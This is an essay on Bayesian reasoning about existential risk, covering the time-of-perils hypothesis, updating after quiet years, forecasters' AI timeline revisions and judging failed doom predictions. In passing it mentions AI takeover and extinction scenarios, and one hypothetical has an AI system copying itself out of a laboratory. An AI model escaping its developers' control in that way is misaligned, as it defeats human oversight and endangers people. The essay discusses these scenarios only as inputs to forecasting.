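The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Those that learn to control the technologies become relatively safe, and the others die out. EA Forum's *Time of perils* uses "time of perils hypothesis" for the view that humanity is in such a period now. If that is right, a fall in the hazard would be of the second kind, because the world itself would become safer. Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6, holds a similar view. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.

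The philosopher David Thorstad examined how much depends on this hypothesis. In the main model of Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and then drops to a much lower level. If that level is 0.1% per century, the model gives:

| Length of the perilous period | Chance of getting through it | Average number of further centuries |
|---|---|---|
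| 2 centuries | 64% | 641 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 330 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 111 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 15 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 4 |
| No end | 0% | 4 |

Someone who expects a high risk this century and a long future for humanity must therefore also believe that the perilous period will be short. Thorstad was mainly interested in the value of reducing the risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life at their present value in the two-century case, but only a tenth of a century in the 50-century case.

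Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so soon. People who think it is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will be more powerful, so their reasoning could equally suggest that the risk will grow. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk enough. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people might ignore the harm to the other 95%. If the world united, its leaders would count everyone, but that would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to them. Thorstad thinks the fall in risk would have to be far larger than this could explain.

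Another argument, from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, the risk may rise for several centuries before falling towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most of the worry is about technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety. And some safety technology is itself dangerous, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

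Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 for the next century. Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perilous period by controlling all other risks, because it raises too many separate questions. He therefore leaves the hypothesis open, although he shows that several of the usual arguments for it are weak.

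*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects to treating every danger as a risk that people run again each century. Nuclear war may be such a risk for as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligent AI could instead be a transition, with less danger afterwards if humanity survives it. The reply suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that it was a subjective judgement.

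Part of the disagreement disappears if the 20% is uncertain. Suppose it is the average of equal credences in a constant 40% risk per century and no risk at all. The chance of lasting ten centuries is then 50%, compared with 11% if the risk is known to be 20%. After five centuries without a catastrophe, the expected risk for the next one is 3%, even though the world has not become safer. Only someone who is confident that the present risk is about 20% needs the time of perils to explain why it would fall.

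If the world keeps getting safer, there can also be a substantial chance that the catastrophe never happens. That chance is about 65% if the risk is 20% this century and halves every century after that. It is zero in Thorstad's model, because the 0.1% risk continues forever.

### Several dangers at once

Hazards from different dangers add up, because only one of them can cause extinction first. If an engineered pandemic has a constant hazard of 1% a year and nuclear war has one of 0.5%, the total is 1.5% a year. Probabilities over longer periods do not add in this way. Over a century, the pandemic alone would have a 63% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war alone would have a 39% chance, which sum to more than 100%. Together, if they are independent, they have a 78% chance. The pandemic accounts for two thirds of this, or 52 percentage points, because it has two thirds of the total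 hazard.

When a forecaster is unsure of the yearly risks, each year without a catastrophe is stronger evidence against the dangers with a high yearly risk than against those with a low one. Suppose the forecaster gives 10% credence to each of two independent doom hypotheses. The first, if true, implies a yearly risk of 5%, and the second implies 0.2%.

| Quiet years | Credence in the fast danger | Credence in the slow danger | Near-term risk from the fast danger | Near-term risk from the slow danger |
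|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 9.1% | 0.042% | 0.018% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 8.3% | 0.003% | 0.017% |

At the start, the fast danger contributes 96% of the near-term risk. After a century without a catastrophe, it contributes about a sixth. The total near-term risk has fallen by a factor of 26, but the risk from the slow danger is almost as high as it was at the start.

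The forecaster can update the credence in each danger separately only if learning about one danger would not change the credence in the other. If both dangers depend on how well governments cooperate, for example, the forecaster has to update the two credences together.

### Old dangers and new ones

Humanity has survived natural dangers for a very long time. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to put an upper limit on the combined extinction risk from asteroids, volcanoes, natural diseases and any other natural cause, known or unknown. They assumed that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and calculated how likely the species was to survive that long at different constant extinction rates.

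| Length of the record | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in a million |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 10 |

They concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The last column gives the chance of survival at each rate, not the chance that the rate is at least that high. The two are equal if the forecaster started with credence spread evenly over all rates.

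Other evidence is consistent with these limits. Estimates of how often mammal species die out go up to about 1.8 per million years, and the typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across arrive about once in 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions need not threaten extinction, since communities in South Africa flourished both before and after the largest of the past 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. One estimate puts such eruptions at once every 17,000 years, but this would break the 1 in 87,000 limit only if every one caused extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also modelled the possibility that survivors get a misleading record, and thought it unlikely to change the result much.

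The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over the whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so the other 199,920 years provide no evidence about them. Applying the 1 in 10 standard to those 80 years gives a much weaker limit on the yearly risk, about 2.9%, or 1 in 35. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would mean an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the most cautious limit on natural risk.

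Some dangers are partly natural. Modern travel could spread a natural disease much further than before, so its old record may understate the present danger. The record still provides a check. For natural disease to now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14 under the most cautious limit, or at least 870 under the strictest.

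Each danger therefore needs its own count of quiet years, starting when the danger began. Suppose a forecaster starts with the same gamma credence for three dangers, with a = 1 and b = 1,000 years. The expected yearly hazard is then 1 in 201,000 for a natural danger with 200,000 quiet years, 1 in 1,080 for nuclear weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for a technology invented this year. The estimate for the new technology comes entirely from the starting credence, and 80 quiet years have changed the estimate for nuclear weapons only slightly.

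This makes the choice of starting credence especially important for new dangers. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* describes a hypothetical cosmologist who has no idea how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that somebody will shut down. The cosmologist spreads credence evenly over 100 orders of magnitude, from 10^−100 to 1, so that each gets 1%. The middle of this range is 10^−50, but the average is 1 in 230, and about nine tenths of that average comes from the 1% of credence on probabilities between 10% and 100%.

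The essay suggests that this kind of averaging favours dangers that nobody can disprove. A commenter instead attributes the problem to the cosmologist's starting credence, because the average depends heavily on the arbitrary lower limit of 10^−100. Raising the limit to 10^−10 would make the average 1 in 23. The averaging is correct if the cosmologist really holds those credences, but a range chosen only to express ignorance gives little reason to believe the result. A record of past years would help a great deal. If the same spread described a yearly risk, 100 years without the disaster would lower the average from 1 in 230 to about 1 in 23,000.

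New dangers can also raise the total hazard while every individual hazard falls. Suppose that people invent a dangerous technology today and another every 50 years, and that the forecaster gives each one the starting credence of a = 1 and b = 1,000 years. After 500 quiet years, the expected hazard of the first technology has fallen from 0.1% to 0.067% a year. But there are now 11 technologies, and their combined hazard is 0.89% a year, almost nine times the starting level.

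## Updating on progress, warnings and revised schedules

Evidence other than quiet years can also change the credence in a doom hypothesis, the dates it implies, or both. For example, AI may improve faster than forecasters expected, a nuclear crisis may end peacefully, or researchers may find a safety method that works. A forecaster can track the credence and the dates together in a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each date.

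Suppose Farah is certain that people will build superintelligent AI, either early (by 2035) or late. Her doom hypothesis is that it will kill everyone. She starts with these credences:

| | Early | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Safe | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The next year brings rapid AI progress. Farah thinks such a year had a 60% chance if superintelligence is coming early and a 20% chance if it is coming late, whether or not it is dangerous. Multiplying each of the four credences by the matching chance gives 6%, 4%, 12% and 10%. These add up to 32%, the overall probability of rapid progress, and dividing each of them by 32% gives her new credences:

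| | Early | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 18.8% | 12.5% | 31.3% |
| Safe | 37.5% | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| Total | 56.3% | 43.8% | 100% |

Her credence in doom has risen only from 30% to 31%, but the probability of an early arrival that ends in doom has risen from 10% to 19%. Her credence changed little because she thinks superintelligence is about equally dangerous at either date, with a 33% chance of doom if it comes early (10/30) and 29% if it comes late (20/70). News that bears only on the date cannot move her credence below 29% or above 33%.

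Someone who thinks an early arrival is much more dangerous than a late one might start with 20% for doom-early, 10% for doom-late, 10% for safe-early and 60% for safe-late. That person also gives 30% to doom and 30% to an early arrival, but the same year of rapid progress raises their credence in doom to 44%.

Other news changes the credence in doom but barely affects the dates. Suppose a new safety method passes a demanding test, and Farah thinks it had a 30% chance of passing if doom is coming and a 60% chance if it is not. Starting from her original table, her credence in doom falls to 18%, while the probability of an early arrival falls only from 30% to 29%.

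### Near misses and warning incidents

A nuclear crisis that ends without war is evidence that crises happen, which raises the estimated risk of war, but also that they can pass without war, which lowers it. If war can only start in a crisis, we can combine these effects by applying Laplace's rule twice to an 80-year record without nuclear war, first to estimate how often crisis years occur and then to estimate how often they lead to war.

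| Crisis years so far | Chance of a crisis next year | Chance that a crisis leads to war | Chance of war next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 26% | 4.5% | 1.2% |

As before, the rule starts from figures that are too high, but the pattern is useful. The estimated chance of war is about twice as high after 20 crises as it would be after 80 calm years, even though each crisis now looks much less dangerous. People who count many near misses should therefore ask how likely each one was to end in war. If 20 crises had each carried a one in three chance of war, Kennedy's lower figure for the Cuban missile crisis, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 0.03%. With a 5% chance each, it would have been 36%.

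Farah can treat a warning incident in the same way as rapid progress. Suppose an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory, and she thinks such an incident had an 80% chance of happening under doom-early, 40% under doom-late, 50% under safe-early and 25% under safe-late. Her credence in doom rises from 30% to 42%, and her credence in an early arrival rises from 30% to 47%. If the period had passed without an incident, her credence would have fallen to 23% for doom and 20% for an early arrival.

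Incidents can also frighten people into taking precautions. If Farah thinks the response will prevent a third of catastrophes, her long-run risk is two thirds of 42%, or 28%. This is slightly lower than before the incident, even though she is now more confident in the doom hypothesis.

### Why credence can drift in one direction

Before the incident, Farah gave it a 38.5% chance. Her two possible later credences average out to 38.5% × 41.6% + 61.5% × 22.8%, or 30%, exactly where she started. The same held for quiet years, and it holds for any evidence E:

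P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. If Farah expected her credence to average 40% next year, she would already have reason to hold 40% today. But the rule only fixes the average, so she can be almost sure which way her credence will move, as long as an unlikely move in the other direction would be large enough to balance it.

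The online essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the example of someone who expects an AI apocalypse unless someone first works out how to make AI safe. Suppose the dangerous AI will arrive in 20 years, and there is a 50% chance that a solution comes before then, with equal probability in each year. There is a 97.5% chance that no solution appears in the first year, which would raise the credence in doom to 51.3%, and a 2.5% chance that one does, which would lower it to zero. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50%. After ten years without a solution the credence is 67%, and after 19 it is 95%.

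This case reverses the earlier 20-year example, with the person waiting for a rescue instead of a catastrophe. The credence climbs every year, but jumping straight to the end of the trend, as friends might advise, would be a mistake because the solution may still arrive. A jump would be right if the person had been relying on one particular obstacle to dangerous AI and then learned that it was gone.

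A steady trend can also come from counting the same evidence repeatedly. One commenter under the essay imagines hearing several people announce a new belief without explaining why they hold it. If they all rely on the same few facts, a listener who updates fully on each announcement will end up too confident. The listener should then lower their confidence rather than extrapolate the trend.

### Carlsmith on predictable updating

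Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI when they tried GPT-4 in 2023. This was reasonable if the model was better than they had expected. But some, including Carlsmith, had expected AI to get about that good. They had accepted the forecast in the abstract and were still shocked when they used the model.

His example was GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be frighteningly capable, and you would put doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your credence in doom today should be 80% × 50% + 20% × 10%, or 42%. Someone who has trouble imagining such a system might guess that they would only put doom at 20% after seeing it, which makes today's figure 18%. If they then see the system and jump to 50%, they probably misjudged how they would react.

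Carlsmith found the same problem in his own report, whose figures implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe once the relevant systems existed. He realised he would be more frightened than that, and raised his estimate of the risk. He accepts that later fears are not always better informed. For example, a person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will feel more likely on the plane, but should not raise their estimate of the danger beforehand for that reason.

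Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely a credence is to grow. The chance that it ever becomes x times as large is at most 1/x, because otherwise the average future credence would be higher than the current one. Someone at 1% should therefore give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. Thorstad once put AI doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called even that too generous. Someone with that credence should give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If an impressive new model would be enough to raise their credence to 1%, and such a model is likely, the original figure was far too low.

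The same reasoning limits how much a forecaster can expect to waver. A reader of Carlsmith's essay considered someone whose probability of doom moves back and forth between 20% and 30%. The chance of moving up is at most 2/3, and the chance of moving back down is at most 7/8, because that move raises the probability of no doom from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore at most about 0.5%.

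Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is true. Someone who considers AI doom unlikely would then expect to become less worried over time. His colleague Katja Grace offered a counterexample. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, which would raise your risk to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see one, which would lower it to zero. You should expect to become more worried, even though you will probably survive.

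A person who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position. Each year of progress removes some of the chance that AGI never comes, so their worry grows until they have evidence about how dangerous it is. In the boat example, though, the worry grows only from 8% to 10%. Somebody who jumps to 50% after passing the place for the sign must have either learned something about the size of the waterfall or started with the wrong figure.

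The dates matter too. Grace's other example is a car trip that has a 10% chance of being cancelled. The risk of an accident rises as the departure time approaches and the trip is still on, then falls during the drive as fewer miles remain. Without a sign or a departure time, the boat example would be more like the earlier desk problem. You would grow calmer with every mile, and if the waterfall were at the very end, your estimate would have become less accurate the whole way.

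Carlsmith did not want people to defend old estimates just to be consistent. Few people have worked out what they would believe after every possible future event, and a first estimate may be bad. He doubted that the evidence since 2021 could fully explain why he had more than doubled his estimate, and thought it better to admit that the first one was a mistake.

### A clock measured in economic impact

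Davidson measured the wait for AGI in research effort and computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the money that AI earns to compare two views of how AI will transform the economy. On the "slow takeoff" view, AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. On the "fast takeoff" view, explosive growth begins while AI's yearly impact is still between $10 million and $10 trillion.

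That range covers six factors of ten. If fast takeoff is equally likely to begin in each of them, the survival function falls by a sixth each time AI's impact grows tenfold. Slow takeoff implies that AI will pass through the whole range without an explosion, so the Bayes factor in its favour is one divided by the share of the range that remains. For someone who starts with 50% on each view:

| AI's yearly impact | Share of the range passed | Bayes factor for slow takeoff | Credence in fast takeoff |
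|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 3/2 | 40% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 33% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 14% |

Christiano guessed that general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which gave the factor of 3/2. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue alone had reached the order of $10 billion by spring 2026, after growing about tenfold each year. At that pace, each calendar year uses up another sixth of the range.

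Another researcher objected that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't commit anyone to a view about how much ordinary AI products will earn, just as nobody can predict the half-life of tritium from the law of conservation of energy. It also should have surprised nobody when software passed $1 billion of work a year, since it was obvious decades ago that machine translation alone could take a good part of a $60 billion industry.

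Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think lesser systems will not transform the world first, so some level of impact has to count against the view. A believer could put all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, so that nothing below $1 trillion would count against it, but would need a reason for choosing that range. I think the objection works against the factor of 3/2, which depends on the even spread, but not against the method, because a forecaster who names a range in advance can apply the same calculation to it.

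### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published an unusually full record of how its views have changed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

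The group thought 2027 was the most likely single year for all this to happen, but its medians, the dates by which it gave a 50% chance, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The group kept the original dates partly because changing them would have been annoying.

The table gives the median dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland forecast for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both said their dates had moved a year and a half earlier, so the medians in the April 2026 row are calculated by subtracting that amount.

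| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the dates moved later, some commentators concluded that the danger had receded. In November 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus told readers in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that they could "rest more easily". The following January, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a revised "doom timeline".

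On 27 January, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that several newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with a newer median or model result. Some had also attributed a result on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's settings. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

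Comparing a most likely year with a median can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 18% to 2028, 14% to 2029, and smaller amounts to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. A reporter who quotes the most likely year first and the median a year later will wrongly report a two-year delay. Kokotajlo's median did move later, by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Measuring from his most likely year, 2027, instead of his median, 2028, overstates that change by a year.

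Medians also move later simply because time passes. If the hazard of AGI is constant at about 13% a year, the median is always five years away, so its date moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. The AI Futures Project, when asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, replied that the uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow. If AGI looks further off, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

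Some revisions reflect a change in the model more than news about the world. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because the group had corrected errors in its model. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which tests AI systems, found that changing one of the 33 settings in that group's next model could move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers.

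Then, in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo now estimated that it doubled every 4 months rather than every 5.5. After seeing what a new Anthropic model could do, he also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one. As a separate check, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

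In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and became more confident in them, because two new methods gave similar answers to the old one. One new method tracks how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed at 2 times normal and the speed needed for an automated coder at 20 times. He assumed that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, so the automated coder would arrive after 21 months, in the spring of 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the automated coder would arrive after 15 months.

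The largest revision came in November 2026, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the original scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace all of a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. They give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

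### How much the November evidence should move a reader

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. Evidence with an overall probability of 4% can make a hypothesis at most 25 times as likely, so a large revision was consistent with Bayes' rule. In an earlier commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argued that many people should have updated sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that AI was speeding up their work, and he thought people could have predicted that a visit to Anthropic would confirm this. Carlsmith made the same point about GPT-4, and how far it applies here depends on the probability each person had given to the result.

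Readers outside the company have less evidence to judge by, because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how many prominent researchers nevertheless became far more alarmed within a few weeks. They were largely reacting to the same METR study, so a reader who has already updated on it should not update again at full strength on each of their announcements.

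Other evidence supports later dates. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real work is messier than benchmarks, and the length of tasks that AI could reliably finish inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Mowshowitz also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, although he expects fast progress.

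### What the revisions imply for extinction

None of these medians is a date for extinction. Several other events could come between a superhuman AI researcher and extinction, including AGI, a point after which people can no longer change the outcome, and an open takeover. After the November revision, Lifland worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee remarked that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder. Christiano saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. According to Mother Jones, most people in the field who fear such outcomes still think they are more likely a few years away.

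Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will come eventually, gives it a 30% chance of causing extinction whenever it comes, and expects extinction to follow AGI by three years, roughly as in the scenario. The overall risk of extinction reaches 15% three years after the median date for AGI. Using Kokotajlo's medians, the forecaster would have put that date at 2031 in April 2025, December 2033 in January 2026, and mid-2032 in April 2026. The long-run risk would have stayed at 30% throughout, so the change in dates reported in the January headlines gave no reason, on these assumptions, to think that humanity was more likely to survive.

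The forecasters' view of the danger seems to have changed much less than their timelines. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, a reader asked how p(doom) had moved over the same period. The reply was that bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out. Companies were building AGI more hastily than expected in 2022, but researchers had made steady progress in understanding how AI systems work.

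The dates can still matter for the long-run risk if extra time would make AGI safer. Lifland and colleagues evidently think it would, since they call for an urgent pause or slowdown. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing extinction if it arrives before 2028 and a 20% chance if it arrives later. Raising the probability of early arrival from 10% to 50% would raise the long-run risk from 23% to 35%.

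Since August the group's dates have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. A forecast of what will actually happen has to allow for a slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown that pushes AGI past 2027 is 30%, the probability of early arrival falls from 50% to 35%. The long-run risk is then 35% × 50% + 65% × 20% = 30.5%, assuming that AGI delayed by a slowdown is as safe as AGI that arrives late for other reasons.

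## Judging a forecaster whose dates have passed

Most people hear doom forecasts from others rather than working them out themselves. If a forecast's date passes without disaster, they have to decide whether to keep listening to the forecaster. They can do this by treating the forecaster's reliability as a hypothesis with its own credence.

Suppose Hugo tells Gita that the chance of nuclear war within five years is 70%. She has a 30% credence that Hugo is a reliable forecaster, one whose probabilities she would do well to adopt. If he is unreliable, she thinks the chance of war in that time is 2%. Her overall forecast is 30% × 70% + 70% × 2%, or 22.4%.

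Five years then pass without a war. The chance of this was 30% if Hugo is reliable and 98% if he isn't. The odds on his reliability therefore fall from 3:7 to 0.9:6.86, and Gita's credence in him falls to about 12%. If Hugo had spread the same 70% evenly over fifty years, he would have given war only a 7% chance in the first five years, and her credence would now be about 29%. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for quiet years with a background risk, except that Hugo's reliability replaces the doom hypothesis.

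Gita still gives Hugo some credence because a reliable forecaster who says 70% should see nothing happen 30% of the time. But suppose he now says 70% for the next five years, and keeps doing so:

| Quiet years | Credence that Hugo is reliable | Gita's risk of war in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 22% |
| 5 | 12% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| 15 | 1.2% | 2.8% |

The last column levels off at 2%. Once Gita no longer believes Hugo, her estimate is what it would have been if she had never heard of him. His mistakes give her no reason to lower it further, although the years without war might if she was unsure of the 2%.

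### What a vague date costs

A forecaster can avoid losing trust by spreading the probability over a long period, but then there is less to gain if the event happens. For Gita, the possible results after five years are:

| Hugo's forecast for the five years | Her credence in him after a war | Her credence in him after no war |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 12% |
| 7% | 60% | 29% |
| 2% | 30% | 30% |

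A war multiplies Gita's odds on Hugo by 35 if he said 70%, but by only 3.5 if he said 7%. If he said 2%, which is what she would have thought anyway, she learns nothing about him whether or not there is a war.

Someone who is unsure of the date should give a vague one, but listeners then have to wait much longer to find out whom to trust. Under the slower forecast, it would take fifty years without catastrophe for Gita's credence to fall to 14%, about as far as it falls in five years under the faster one.

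If extinction happened, nobody would be left to credit the forecaster, so a forecast of extinction can only lose trust. Forecasters can gain trust only by also predicting smaller, earlier events. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this in *AI 2027* and later graded their own predictions for 2025.

### When a revised date is honest

A forecaster can move a predicted date later without making excuses. If a doom hypothesis implies a catastrophe between 2000 and 2100, with each year equally likely, the median date is 2050. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, only the years to 2100 remain, and the median becomes 2075.

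The same fifty years must also lower the credence in the hypothesis. For a forecaster who started at 60%:

| Year reached without a catastrophe | Median date if the hypothesis is true | Credence in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2050 | 60% |
| 2025 | Mid-2062 | 53% |
| 2050 | 2075 | 43% |
| 2075 | Mid-2087 | 27% |
| 2090 | 2095 | 13% |

This gives a test for an honest revision. From the probability that the forecaster originally gave to the years that have passed, assuming the hypothesis was true, we can work out what their credence should be now. If their figure is higher, we can ask what other evidence made up the difference. Someone who says "60%, median 2050" in 2000 and "60%, median 2075" in 2050 needs evidence that doubles the odds on the hypothesis.

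An honest forecaster may have to stop giving a median date. At the start of this example, the median is 2083, when the overall probability of catastrophe passes 50%. It moves later as years pass without a catastrophe, until in 2033 the forecaster's credence in the doom hypothesis falls to 50%. After that, there is no date by which the forecaster thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not.

People can also fail the test when they replace a fast theory with a slow one. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a catastrophe within ten years, 30% to a later one, and 40% to none. Ten years without a catastrophe rule out the fast theory, and the other two possibilities should grow in proportion. The slow theory rises to 30/70, or 43%, and the chance of no catastrophe rises to 57%. The mistake is to move all of the fast theory's 30% to the slow theory, which keeps the total probability of catastrophe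 at 60%.

### Bertrand Russell on nuclear war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made several forecasts about nuclear weapons, and the deadlines for two of them have passed. In 1950 he wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the century ended: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a huge loss of population, or a single government would control all the major weapons. None of them happened. UnHerd offers several explanations, including divine providence, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the fear of mutual destruction.

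Russell gave no number, but his wording suggests about 95%. A reader who gave him a 30% chance of being reliable, and put the chance of any of the three at 20% if he was not, should have lowered that 30% to 2.6% by 2001.

His next forecast was less confident. In February 1958, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958), Russell gave the human race an even chance of surviving another 40 years. Once 1998 had passed, the same reader, with a fallback of 5% for extinction by that year, should have lowered the 30% only to 18%. Survival hardly counts as a failure of a forecast that gave it an even chance. The forecast corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1.7% a year, which would still have given humanity a 31% chance of lasting from 1958 to the end of 2026.

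Survival is weak evidence that the danger was small. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) compares the Cold War to Russian roulette with one or two bullets, where the player will probably live but has still taken a terrible risk. With two bullets in six chambers, the player has a 67% chance of surviving one pull of the trigger. Someone who thought two bullets and none were equally likely should, after seeing the player survive, lower the probability of two bullets only from 50% to 40%.

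Russell made the 1958 forecast while campaigning for a ban on the hydrogen bomb, so he hoped that people would act to prove it wrong. A quiet period is weaker evidence against a warning if people took precautions because of it. But the great powers kept their bombs, and Russell had said that deterrence would not work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that deterrence did work in a sense, but denies that it was wise to rely on it.

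In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967, Russell said that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had let the world live "till the next crisis" by backing down over Cuba, and asked whether people could count on this always happening. The question is reasonable, but without a date or a probability, no number of years without nuclear war can settle whether he was right to be so worried.

### Past false alarms

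Many people think a long record of failed warnings is a reason to ignore new ones. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as dangers people expected to destroy civilisation, and adds AI as the latest. It accepts that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning, but argues that so many similar fears suggest a common cause. It also finds almost no such fears during the Industrial Revolution, apart from a worry that Britain would run out of coal.

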